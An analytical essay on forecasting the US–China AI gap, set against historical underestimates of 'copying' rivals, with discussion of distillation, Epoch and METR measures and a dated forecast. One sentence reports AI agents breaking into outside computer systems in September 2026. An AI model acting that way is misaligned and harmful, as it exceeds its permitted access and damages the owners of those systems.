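Sunny Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. One team, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had tested Chinese models for signs of foreign origin. Output from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified the model as Claude, created by Anthropic, and output from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Lambert, who doubts that distillation matters so much, also thinks that Chinese models identify themselves as Claude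 because their developers trained them on Claude's answers.

Cheung calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in his summary, but describes its role as "not decisive" in his conclusion. Because Chinese journals take a year or two to publish, the papers mostly describe experiments with American models from 2023 and 2024. If Lambert is right about the trend, distillation probably contributed more then than it does now.

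### Other explanations for the progress

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, listing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other factors. Both accounts may be biased, since the official's government was pressing China to stop the practice and the two people may have wanted credit for colleagues. But the second account fits the public record, because Chinese companies have published methods such as GRPO that American researchers now use.

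Epoch AI has a more general reason to doubt that copying explains most of Chinese AI progress. A follower that learned every detail of a rival's model on launch day would still have to train its own, while the rival kept working. The follower would also have to find out which methods work on its own data and machines. Accounts published when MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares show that both companies used more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

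If copying made experiments unnecessary, followers should use a larger share of their computing power for the final training run than leaders do. Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but the figures at least rule out the idea that these Chinese companies simply copy a finished recipe.

Distilled answers also replace the work of human experts, whom American companies pay billions of dollars, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge describes buying this work as distilling from humans, and says that Chinese companies use American models instead because they are much cheaper. He sees no shortage of Chinese experts who could do the work, though he does not know how large China's industry for it already is. CNAS takes that industry's small size as a sign that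 Chinese companies depend on distillation. Both could be right, since a company that can get answers cheaply has little reason to pay experts for them.

American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines did the first stage of training its Inkling model independently, then began the next stage with material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It could do so lawfully because Kimi's weights are open.

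Few people would conclude from this that Thinking Machines can only follow Moonshot. It also doesn't clearly show Chinese originality, because some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come from Claude.

Chinese companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent companies rely on it more than big technology firms, which have plenty of their own data. Anthropic's figures fit this poorly, since the largest distillation campaign it reported was Alibaba's.

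### The unmeasured share

Nobody has measured what share of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice to measure it, once with the distilled data and once without. Researchers have neither the model's training data nor the distilled answers, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Test scores alone cannot show how much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in mathematics, science and programming, and do worse on abstract puzzles. CNAS notes that distillation could produce this pattern, because technical skills may be easier to extract. But Chinese developers could also produce it by working hardest on the skills that customers pay for.

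Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, which is the nearest thing to an estimate. It considers the evidence weak, and some of it comes from American models that their own makers distilled. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut a follower's needs to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. That would help a great deal, but the follower would still have to make up the rest in some other way or stay behind. The estimate covers only computing needs, so it cannot be converted into a percentage of progress.

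Distillation's share of Chinese progress is harder to estimate because outsiders do not know how many advanced chips Chinese companies have smuggled in or rented abroad. Suppose an American company would need 100 units of computing to train a model, and a Chinese company matches that model with what outsiders believe to be 20. Distillation and better methods would have to explain a fivefold saving. If the Chinese company really used 40, they would have to explain only a 2.5-fold saving. Analysts who undercount the chips would therefore give too much credit to distillation, Chinese engineering, or both.

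Distillation is also partly a way to get computing power. Lambert points out that a company that has money but too few chips can pay for an American model's answers, and so use American machines to make its training data. Anthropic, however, argues that a company needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale. If both are right, a Chinese company with more chips would need American answers less but could make more use of them, so even an accurate count of its chips would not show how much of its progress came from distillation.

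## Whether the judgement produced underestimates

Each of the eight cases contains at least one underestimate of the rival, and seven also contain an overestimate. The table lists one prominent dismissal from each case and shows whether its origin claim (that the rival copied) and its ceiling claim (that the rival could not match or pass the leader through its own work) proved true.

| Case | Judgement | Origin claim | Ceiling claim | Error | Overcorrection |
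|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese aircraft | Japan cannot compete for 20 years (1927) | True until the early 1930s | False | Underestimate, about 10 years | Yes, in 1942, no figure |
| Soviet atomic bomb | First test most probable in mid-1953 (1949) | True | False | Underestimate, nearly 4 years | Yes, about bombers to carry it |
| Soviet bombers | Soviet factories cannot reproduce a B-29 (1946) | True | False | Underestimate, no date given | Yes, at least 55 bombers a month |
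| Soviet rockets | Captured Germans explain them (1957) | True of the first missiles only | False | Underestimate by press and public, no figure | Yes, about 400 missiles |
| Japanese cars and chips | Success comes from imitation, cheap labour and subsidies | Largely true | False | Underestimate, no figure given | Yes, about computers, no figure |
| Soviet computers | Copies of IBM machines will lag (1985) | True | True | None | No |
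| Chinese manufacturing | China is unlikely to lead (2014) | Partly true | False for batteries and trains, true so far for jet engines | Underestimate in some industries | None scored |
| Chinese language models | At least 2–3 years behind (2023) | Partly true, share unmeasured | Open | Underestimate, 10 months or more | Yes, about 5 months |

The origin claim was at least partly true in every case. The ceiling claim was false in five cases, true for Soviet computers, mixed for Chinese manufacturing and still open for language models. Since all of these rivals had copied something, copying alone cannot explain why Toyota surpassed the companies it learned from and the Soviet computer industry did not.

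The eight cases include 43 scored forecasts and claims, some of them by the same people. Two are still open. Of the other 41, 23 were underestimates, nine were overestimates and nine were about right. Ten of the 41 concern the first Soviet atomic bomb. Without them, there are 16 underestimates, six overestimates and nine that were about right.

These totals depend heavily on what is counted. In 1960 and 1961, American agencies and armed services made eight forecasts of Soviet missile numbers, all too high for mid-1961. Counting each separately would raise the number of overestimates from nine to 17, while underestimates would stay at 23.

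### What separated errors from correct forecasts

Old information led to some of the clearest errors, such as the 1939 reports on Japanese aircraft and the 1957 guess at the design of a Soviet long-range missile. But Elon Musk had up-to-date information about BYD's cars and was still wrong about the company's future.

Secrecy made errors larger in both directions. American analysts had little evidence, and they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, then expected far more Soviet bombers and missiles than were built. A forecaster who knows only that a rival is secretive therefore has good reason to widen the forecast range, but no reason to shift it up or down.

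A fast-moving technology gave BYD many chances to catch up, but it hurt Soviet computer makers, who had to keep following IBM's changes.

Forecasts of how much a weak industry could produce were mostly right. Lieutenant Colonel Crane was right that Japan would run short of pilots and aircraft, and Vannevar Bush was right that the Soviet Union would need years to build up a large stock of atomic bombs. General Groves also reasoned from weak industry, but his forecast was off by up to 16 years. He was predicting a single project, which a state can put ahead of everything else.

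Intel's underestimate of Japanese chip factories fits none of these explanations. Japan's chip industry was plainly strong, and Intel's executives had current reports from Tokyo but did not believe them.

### Whether belief in copying caused the errors

Copying was the stated reason, or part of it, for only four of the 23 underestimates. British officials in the early 1920s assumed that Japan could not improve on foreign aircraft, and American officers made similar judgements in 1927 and 1939. In its 1980 forecast about Soviet computers, the CIA cited both the decision to follow IBM and weak chips. The 1957 guess at the weight of a Soviet warhead could almost count as a fifth case, because analysts had based their imaginary missile on engines that Germans had worked on.

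The other underestimates had different stated reasons, including scarce uranium, Japanese subsidies, Communist Party control and the quality of the product then on sale. Two forecasts that were based on copying have held up so far: the Gilli brothers' view that China could not quickly match American jet engines by copying, and the view in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article that China was not about to surge ahead in AI.

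Four is probably an undercount, since people do not always write down what they take for granted. Intel's executives talked about subsidies, but the economist Nathan Rosenberg thought the idea of Japan as a "mere imitator" had helped delay American study of its factories.

A stricter test is whether the forecast would have been better if the forecaster had not held the belief. For the Soviet atomic bomb, it probably would not have been. Houghton reports that President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, which is the ceiling claim in its plainest form. But the CIA's analysts based their date on uranium estimates and American experience, and they would have reached the same date even if they had admired Soviet physicists.

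According to Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence on the German bomb programme succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and that the later effort against the Soviet Union lacked such central control. This may explain why the CIA missed the Soviet reactor, but it does not explain Groves's own forecasts, which were worse than the CIA's.

The best evidence that the belief in copying caused errors comes from American assessments of Japanese aircraft. American officers had good performance figures for the B5N attack aircraft, and an observer with no fixed idea about Japanese designers would have had to ask who had designed it. But Pyke found that after 1937 American reports also became less accurate about Japanese pilots and tactics, which a belief about copied designs does not explain. Secrecy or a generally low opinion of the Japanese might.

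Germany between the wars is a useful comparison because its engineers had no reputation as copyists. *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (Forest, 2003) reviews the nine cases in Thomas Mahnken's study of foreign military innovation. American attachés in Germany were talented, had close relations with German officers and learned some closely held secrets, but the Americans never properly understood German air power or Germany's ballistic and cruise missiles.

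Mahnken found that intelligence services watched familiar weapons more closely than new ones. They were also better at spotting small changes to weapons already proven in war, and at recognising innovations that their own side was exploring. These tendencies would lead analysts to miss a rival's original work, whatever they thought of its designers.

The CIA found a related habit when it reviewed its own work. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes nearly 150 studies, written between 1955 and 1962, that compared earlier estimates with events. A 1958 study of more than 80 estimates about the Soviet Union found most of the judgements sound but identified three "truly serious" errors, all political. It traced the most important mistakes to "resistance to the idea that change and development would occur" in the Soviet bloc.

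The imitation judgement often involves the same resistance to change. Analysts who say that a rival copies are usually describing what it has done so far, and their mistake is to assume that it will keep copying. The attachés in Tokyo, for example, assessed Japanese aircraft correctly for about a decade before their assessments became wrong.

Plain overconfidence is another possible cause. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines over 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, and treats overconfidence as a general problem among them. Overconfident people choose ranges that are too narrow, so they overestimate as well as underestimate.

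### Errors in the other direction

*Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the historian and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff, lists the main American errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s. By a simple count, four were underestimates and eight were overestimates. Analysts underestimated the growth of military spending, the early size of the army, the medium bomber force and uranium production. They overestimated heavy bombers, tanker aircraft, long-range missiles, submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters, the early stock of nuclear weapons and the later size of the army. In 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, but it never had more than about 70.

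Garthoff blames missing information and a preference for assuming the worst plausible case. Intelligence officers thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money on extra weapons. That preference raises estimates, so it may have hidden some of the effect of a low opinion of Soviet technology.

Sputnik led the agencies to overcorrect their estimates of when the long-range missile would enter service. In March 1957 they expected it in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. After the launch, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction", they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959.

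Abbot Smith, who helped to run the CIA's estimates office, offered a different explanation for the missile gap in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He wrote that the forecasts rested mainly on American experts' views of how many missiles a country could build after a successful test. He denied that Khrushchev's boasts had fooled anyone, although CIA analysts had accepted one of them as fact in June 1959. He thought the experts may have been right about what the Soviets could build, and that the error was to assume they would build it.

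Smith also checked how well the agencies had forecast the Soviet weapons he considered most important. The table lists four of them and the first Soviet fusion test, which he discusses separately.

| Estimate made | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Jet medium bombers in 1952 | 1954 | Overestimate, 2 years |
| March 1953 | Fusion test possible by mid-1955 | August 1953 | Underestimate, nearly 2 years |
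| October 1954 | Long-range missile about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | 1960 | Underestimate, 3 years on the main date |
| 1959 | Anti-missile defence in 1963–66 | 1968 | Overestimate, 2 to 5 years |
| 1965 | Submarine with 6–12 missiles, in service 1967–68 | 1968, with 16 missiles | Underestimate, 4 missiles or more |

On 18 August 1953, six days after the Soviets tested a fusion device, another estimate warned that they might test one at any time.

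Smith concluded that no important new Soviet weapon had appeared in 15 or 20 years without advance notice in an estimate. He chose the list himself and had a reputation to defend, and his standard for "advance notice" is generous, since an estimate can meet it with a date that is three years off. Still, the errors include both overestimates and underestimates, and nothing in his account suggests that any came from a belief that the Soviets could only copy.

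By the late 1960s the agencies had the opposite problem with missile numbers. Smith accepted that recent forecasts of the Soviet missile force had been much too low. CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972), which reviewed the agency's forecasts after five years, likewise found that they had often been too low on numbers but had overestimated the speed of Soviet progress in weapons technology. People who thought of the Soviet Union as a backward imitator with large factories would have overestimated the numbers and underestimated the technological progress.

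The 1972 review also explains that some errors are hard to score because a forecast can change the policy of the country that made it, and so change what the rival does. For example, an estimate that Soviet missiles would soon carry several accurate warheads helped to justify an American anti-missile system, which probably encouraged the Soviets to agree to limits on such systems.

### Larger samples of forecasts

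Historians know about most of the eight cases because the rival surprised somebody, which makes dismissive judgements look less accurate than they are. Suppose officials dismissed 100 rivals as copiers and were wrong about 20 of them. If historians study all 20 mistakes but only one in 20 of the 80 correct judgements, they will have 24 cases and find an error rate of 83 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

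To avoid this problem, researchers have to start from a list of cases that does not depend on surprises, such as foreign nuclear weapons programmes. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published a study of American estimates of these programmes in 2014. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly.

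Koch writes in *Weapons grade* that Montgomery counted overestimates in nine of the 16 countries, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. Montgomery and Mount blamed existing policy most, because analysts tended to give graver warnings as relations with a country worsened. The conference paper also found smaller effects from cultural and organisational biases.

Montgomery's research suggests that knowing about borrowed technology can also lead to overestimates. American and Israeli officials feared that Russian help with a power station would speed Iran towards a bomb. Montgomery thinks that foreign help is often counterproductive, and notes that Libya and Iraq failed despite receiving a lot of it. Officials who see foreign parts arriving may thus expect the rival to succeed soon, while analysts who make the imitation judgement would expect it to lag.

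Later evidence weakened one of his examples. He doubted American claims from the early 2000s that North Korea was enriching uranium, but in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges.

Alex Bollfrass, another political scientist, reached nearly the opposite result. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. He also reports that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Estimates were less accurate for large programmes and for those that relied heavily on imports.

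The two studies' results probably differ because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount's result is about countries, so Iraq counts once, however many reports analysts wrote about it. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, many of which may have been easy, such as a judgement that a country with no suitable reactor was not close to a bomb. Smith warned in 1969 that, for this reason, a score covering every judgement would mean as little as a major league baseball team's average against amateurs.

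Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. About 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, an improvement Miller attributes to learning from the early failures. They were about what governments intended, not what their engineers could do.

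Nobody has an accuracy figure for intelligence estimates as a whole. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) quotes a scholar who asked how bad the record was and answered that "no one knows". The nuclear studies show that underestimating a rival is not a general rule, since one finds mostly overestimates and another mostly correct judgements. None of the three set out to test whether a belief in copying made estimates worse.

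### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, one of the three writers who put Chinese language models at least two years behind in 2023, thinks that Americans also tend to overestimate China. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that analysts concentrate on a country's capacity to invent. He would give more weight to its "diffusion capacity", the ability to spread inventions through its economy. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he stresses that the distinction matters most when the two capacities differ widely.

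Suppose a country invents a machine tool that doubles a worker's output, but only one factory in ten installs it. If all the factories are the same size, total output rises by 10 per cent. A rival copies the tool and puts it in six factories out of ten, and its output rises by 60 per cent. Someone counting inventions would still put the first country ahead.

Ding concludes that a country with many inventions and poor diffusion will look stronger than it is. He applies this to China in an interview, Costigan's *U.S. May Be Overstating China’s Technological Prowess*. The Soviet Union fits the argument well. The CIA made roughly the adjustment Ding recommends when it added about four years to the Soviet lag in large computers to allow for the quantity and quality of production.

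The same argument implies that analysts who count inventions will underestimate a country that is good at using other people's, as Japan was in the 1970s and 1980s.

China's diffusion of technology is poor in some industries but not in others. Ding's claim is about the economy as a whole, so a few strong industries, such as high-speed rail and car batteries, do not refute it, but they make it a poor guide to any one industry. It is also a poor guide to single weapons, since the Soviet Union needed only one working reactor to make the plutonium for its first bomb.

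## Forecasting the gap between American and Chinese AI

Only four of the 23 underestimates in the historical cases rested openly on copying, and nine other forecasts were too high. A forecaster therefore can't fix the problem by rating every rival a little higher. It helps more to answer separately some questions that earlier forecasters ran together:

1. State the lag, its date and the measure behind it.
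2. List the evidence that the rival copies.
3. Ask, as a separate question, what the copying implies for the future.
4. Write down what would change the forecast.
5. Fix a date, and score the forecast on that date by the same measure.

People most often skip the question of what copying implies. Scott Bessent, for example, concluded directly from Chinese distillation that China "can never get ahead".

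### Forecasts that someone can score

Heim (2025) wrote in April 2025 that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year", but did not say by what measure. The forecast was right on a broad test of knowledge, where Chinese models had drawn level by November, but wrong on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where the best Chinese model of December was about seven months behind.

*How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, is about how long after the first Western developer a Chinese developer will train a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The median of 14 forecasters was 11.6 months. Anyone could score the question, because it depends only on when developers use a fixed amount of computing. But DeepSeek came close to OpenAI with much less computing, so the answer will be weak evidence of whose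 models are better.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than 15 and more than 40. By March a new Claude model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original guess, but it had added harder tasks by then, so nobody can score her forecast cleanly. Forecasters should say in advance how to score a forecast if the test changes.

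### The lag today and the lag at the next American release

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, came 4.4 to 5.3 months after American models with comparable scores on the ECI. This lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so if none had appeared by mid-September, it would have been 6.4 to 7.3 months.

The gap therefore looks smallest when measured on the day of a Chinese launch, and the gap in points can jump within a week. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 points behind the best American model. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 10.7 points. The lag expected at the next American release is more useful for planning. It equals today's lag plus the time until that release, minus any reduction from a new Chinese model in the meantime.

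The counterfactual lag is how far Chinese AI would trail American AI if Chinese companies could no longer draw on American work. Nobody can observe this lag, but arguments based on copying depend on it.

### What eight months means

The same lag in months matters more when the leader is moving faster. If the time horizon doubles every *D* months, a model *m* months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(*m*/*D*).

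Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks the best models can do half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an eight-month lag means a factor of about 4.7 in task length, so if the best American models can do 27-hour tasks half the time, a model eight months behind can do tasks of just under six hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about an earlier update, gives METR's old estimate of seven months per doubling. At that rate, an eight-month lag meant a factor of only about 2.2, and a rival would have had to trail by almost 16 months for the factor to reach 4.7.

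The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months barely changes. By Epoch AI's scores, DeepSeek R1 beat the best American models of the previous September, so in January 2025 it was at most about four months behind, half the lag Zvi Mowshowitz estimated. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time in 2024 at about 185 days, which makes four months a factor of about 1.6. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July 2026, which at the newer pace is a factor of about 2.6. Both factors are inferred from the trend, not measured by testing the two Chinese models directly.

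The doubling time estimate is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Within that range, horizons would grow by a factor of between 4.1 and 5.5 in eight months. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so "27 hours" might really be 12 or 62. This matters little when comparing two models if the error affects both alike.

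However, equal multiples can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The longest horizon was only about an hour in March 2025, so R1 probably had an easier gap to close than K3 did.

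The figures also apply only to tasks with checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A few months' lead may make little difference yet on work like that.

### Why eight points can be four months or eight

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models in 2026, most of them Chinese, trailed by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. The table, which uses scores and dates that Epoch AI published in September, shows that it is hard to convert one figure into the other.

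| Way of converting about 8 points | Months |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models | 4 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) to GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.9 |
| Trend since September 2024, 14 points a year | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 8.5 |
| Trend for models without step-by-step reasoning, 6 points a year | 16 |

American scores rise in jumps, so the estimated lag depends on whether the jumps are smoothed out. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April 2026. The first American model to score higher, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier and scored two points more. By release dates, K2.6 was five months behind. Epoch AI's trend line, which smooths out the jumps, crossed 151.0 at the end of August 2025, making the lag 7.6 months.

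The two methods agree for K3, for which the trend gives a lag of 5.1 months. Epoch AI has raised K3's preliminary score by about two points since July, but it has raised Claude Fable 5's by a similar amount, so the lag barely changed. The remaining uncertainty is larger than the difference between the methods. K3's score has a 90 per cent interval from 154.7 to 159.7, and the trend line reached those two scores 7.3 and 3.1 months before K3's release. A one-month change in the lag based on a single model is therefore within the margin of error.

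### Homegrown and borrowed ability

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, and the use of American models as research assistants. They single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and because American companies could do something about it.

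The post responds to proposals to slow American AI development. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for pacing the frontier. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running AI research below full speed while continuing to sell AI. If American companies did this without an agreement with China, they would need to know how fast China could advance without them.

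The present lag is not enough to forecast the gap. In July 2026, K3 was about 6 points below Epoch AI's trend for American models. This table assumes that American companies cut off all help and then either continue to gain 14 points a year or slow to 7. The Chinese speeds are invented.

| Chinese progress without American help | Gap after a year, US at full speed | Gap after a year, US at half speed |
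|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 8 points | 1 point |
| 7 points a year | 13 points | 6 points |
| 3 points a year | 17 points | 10 points |

All three rows start from the same gap and are compatible with Chinese companies having roughly kept pace while they had help. If those companies can gain 12 points a year without help, the United States would lose nearly its whole lead by spending a year at half speed. If they can gain only 3, American companies could halve their speed and still widen the lead. If American companies slowed down without cutting off the help, copying could bring Chinese models up to the American level but not beyond it.

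This arithmetic oversimplifies, because people keep what they have learned. A researcher who trained in California and moved back to Beijing counts as US-derived in this scheme, but no American policy will take that training away. CNAS (2026) makes a similar point about models. Once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from the Chinese model instead, so the effect of a cut-off might take a while to appear. Historians have the same difficulty with cases that ended long ago. Even with the archives, Burr could estimate only that spying saved the Soviets a year or two on the atomic bomb, which implies that they would otherwise have lagged by five or six years instead of four.

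Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down, and his reason depends less on who copied whom. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability (roughly the square root of 3.5). American companies could then match China's research speed with a fraction of their computing power and use the rest for safety and security. He also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling models or stealing their weights, so he wants American companies to use the time to secure their laboratories.

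Parrack's argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio being right. He considers the possibilities that export controls fail during a slowdown or that China pools its computing power and the United States can't. Still, computing power is easier to estimate than how much of China's ability is homegrown, so it is a better basis for policy.

### Signs of growing or shrinking dependence

Followers that overtook their rivals usually showed signs beforehand that they were becoming less dependent on them. Japan stopped importing aircraft engines in 1932, and General Electric eventually licensed robots from Hitachi. Equivalent signs in AI would be a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips, or Chinese companies paying experts for training data they could have distilled from American models.

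American developers have already adopted a Chinese training method, GRPO. Chinese engineers have also had to solve problems that were less urgent for Americans, and copying a rival's model doesn't teach a company how to solve them. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described how Moonshot built Kimi K2 Thinking to run with each parameter stored in only four bits, which makes the model cheaper to use. American companies do such work too, he wrote, but it is much more central at Chinese ones, largely out of necessity.

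The Soviet computer industry is an example of entrenched dependence. It could start each generation of computers only after IBM had released its own, and the lag stayed at seven or eight years. Even a complete Japanese factory didn't shorten it. The clearest sign of such dependence in Chinese AI would be a lag that grows when access to American technology is cut.

That test may be under way, since the American campaign against distillation became much more public in September 2026. The models of 2027 will be better evidence than those of this autumn, because a training run can take about three months and Chinese companies may have stockpiled answers from American models. But Chinese companies are also short of chips, which would make the lag grow too. Looking at which fields the lag grows in might help separate the two causes. If Nathan Lambert is right that distillation helps most in fields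 where American models are far ahead, losing it should hurt there first, whereas a shortage of chips should limit the size of models and the number of experiments in every field.

Forecasters should also expect to lose some of their evidence. Japanese aircraft factories stopped admitting visitors at about the time their designers stopped needing foreign help. If Chinese companies published fewer papers and released fewer of their models' weights, analysts would hear of fewer Chinese inventions even if there were just as many.

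### Reasons to expect a wider or narrower gap

Several people argued in November 2026 that the United States would stay ahead or extend its lead. Ahmed thought Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution publication, put the current American lead at six to nine months. He said America had about seven times China's computing capacity, more revenue, and the ability to attract talent, including many Chinese researchers.

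In September, China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reported estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion a year, while six leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were earning about $10.5 billion. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that such handicaps compound, because too few chips means fewer experiments, and fewer serious users means less data about where a model fails.

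These are good arguments, but similar ones led to poor forecasts earlier in the year. In January, analysts said the chip shortage could widen the gap, but by July it had narrowed. *Gradient Flow* also said the American advantage in coding agents was not shrinking, a few months before K3 was nearly as good at everyday coding as the models on sale. A nine-month lag would not be unusual, since Epoch AI has recorded one as long as 14 months since 2023.

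The case for a narrower gap depends mostly on developments that take years. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that export controls cannot indefinitely stop China from making advanced chips, and that China will reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years". TIME points out that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, which would matter a great deal if it had the chips to use it. China has sometimes obtained chips in bulk despite the controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The dies trailed the best American chips by about four years, but together had the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s.

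The arguments for a wider gap look stronger in a one-year forecast to anyone who thinks computing power drives progress, but they look much weaker over five or ten years, because Chinese chip makers will have had time to improve.

### How far AI resembles aircraft or chips

Language models resemble electric cars more than fighter aircraft because the follower gets many attempts. Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026 and announced K3 in July, while the J-20 took about 20 years. Chinese models do not have to be compatible with American ones, so Chinese companies can avoid the trap that caught Soviet computer makers. They can also read extensive published research and download one another's models, which no aircraft designer could do.

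But language models run on chips, which, like jet engines, take many years to learn to make. China could be five months behind in models and a decade behind in the machines that make the chips for them. For now, staying that close in models depends partly on getting around the lag in chipmaking machines.

No historical case has a parallel to AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this has gone at one company, and *Newsroom America* reports that METR found a possible doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. If it could, followers lack useful information that they can't get from published papers.

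Suppose American models double their makers' research speed, while Chinese models, being weaker, raise it by only 60 per cent. The gap between two otherwise equal companies would then widen, because the Chinese one would make only about ten months of American progress in a year. In the economists' theory of catching up, the follower's advantage shrinks as the gap closes, but the theory doesn't account for a lead that helps the leader extend it. On the other hand, Chinese researchers can also use American models when they can get access, and the models are still poor at choosing what to research. The historical cases are probably a good guide to the next year or two, but a less reliable one the more of the research AI does.

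### A forecast for July 2027

Here is what the five steps might produce in December 2026.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lag and date | 4.4 to 5.3 months on 16 July 2026, by ECI scores and American release dates |
| Evidence of copying | Strong that Chinese companies distil; nobody knows the share of progress |
| What copying implies | Slower progress if access ends, by an unknown amount |
| What would change the forecast | Chinese models falling behind most in the fields where American ones lead; a leading model trained only on Chinese chips |
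| Forecast | On 1 July 2027 the best Chinese model is 7 months behind, with an 80 per cent chance of 4 to 12 |
| Scoring | The ECI as Epoch AI publishes it that day, or CAISI's estimate if the index has ended |

The lag has averaged seven months since 2023. K3 is a reason to forecast a shorter lag and the chip shortage a reason to forecast a longer one, and there isn't enough evidence to say which matters more. The range of 4 to 12 months is also a judgement, a little narrower than the 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded. It is still very wide, because if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a four-month lag means about a twofold difference in task length and a 12-month lag means a tenfold difference.
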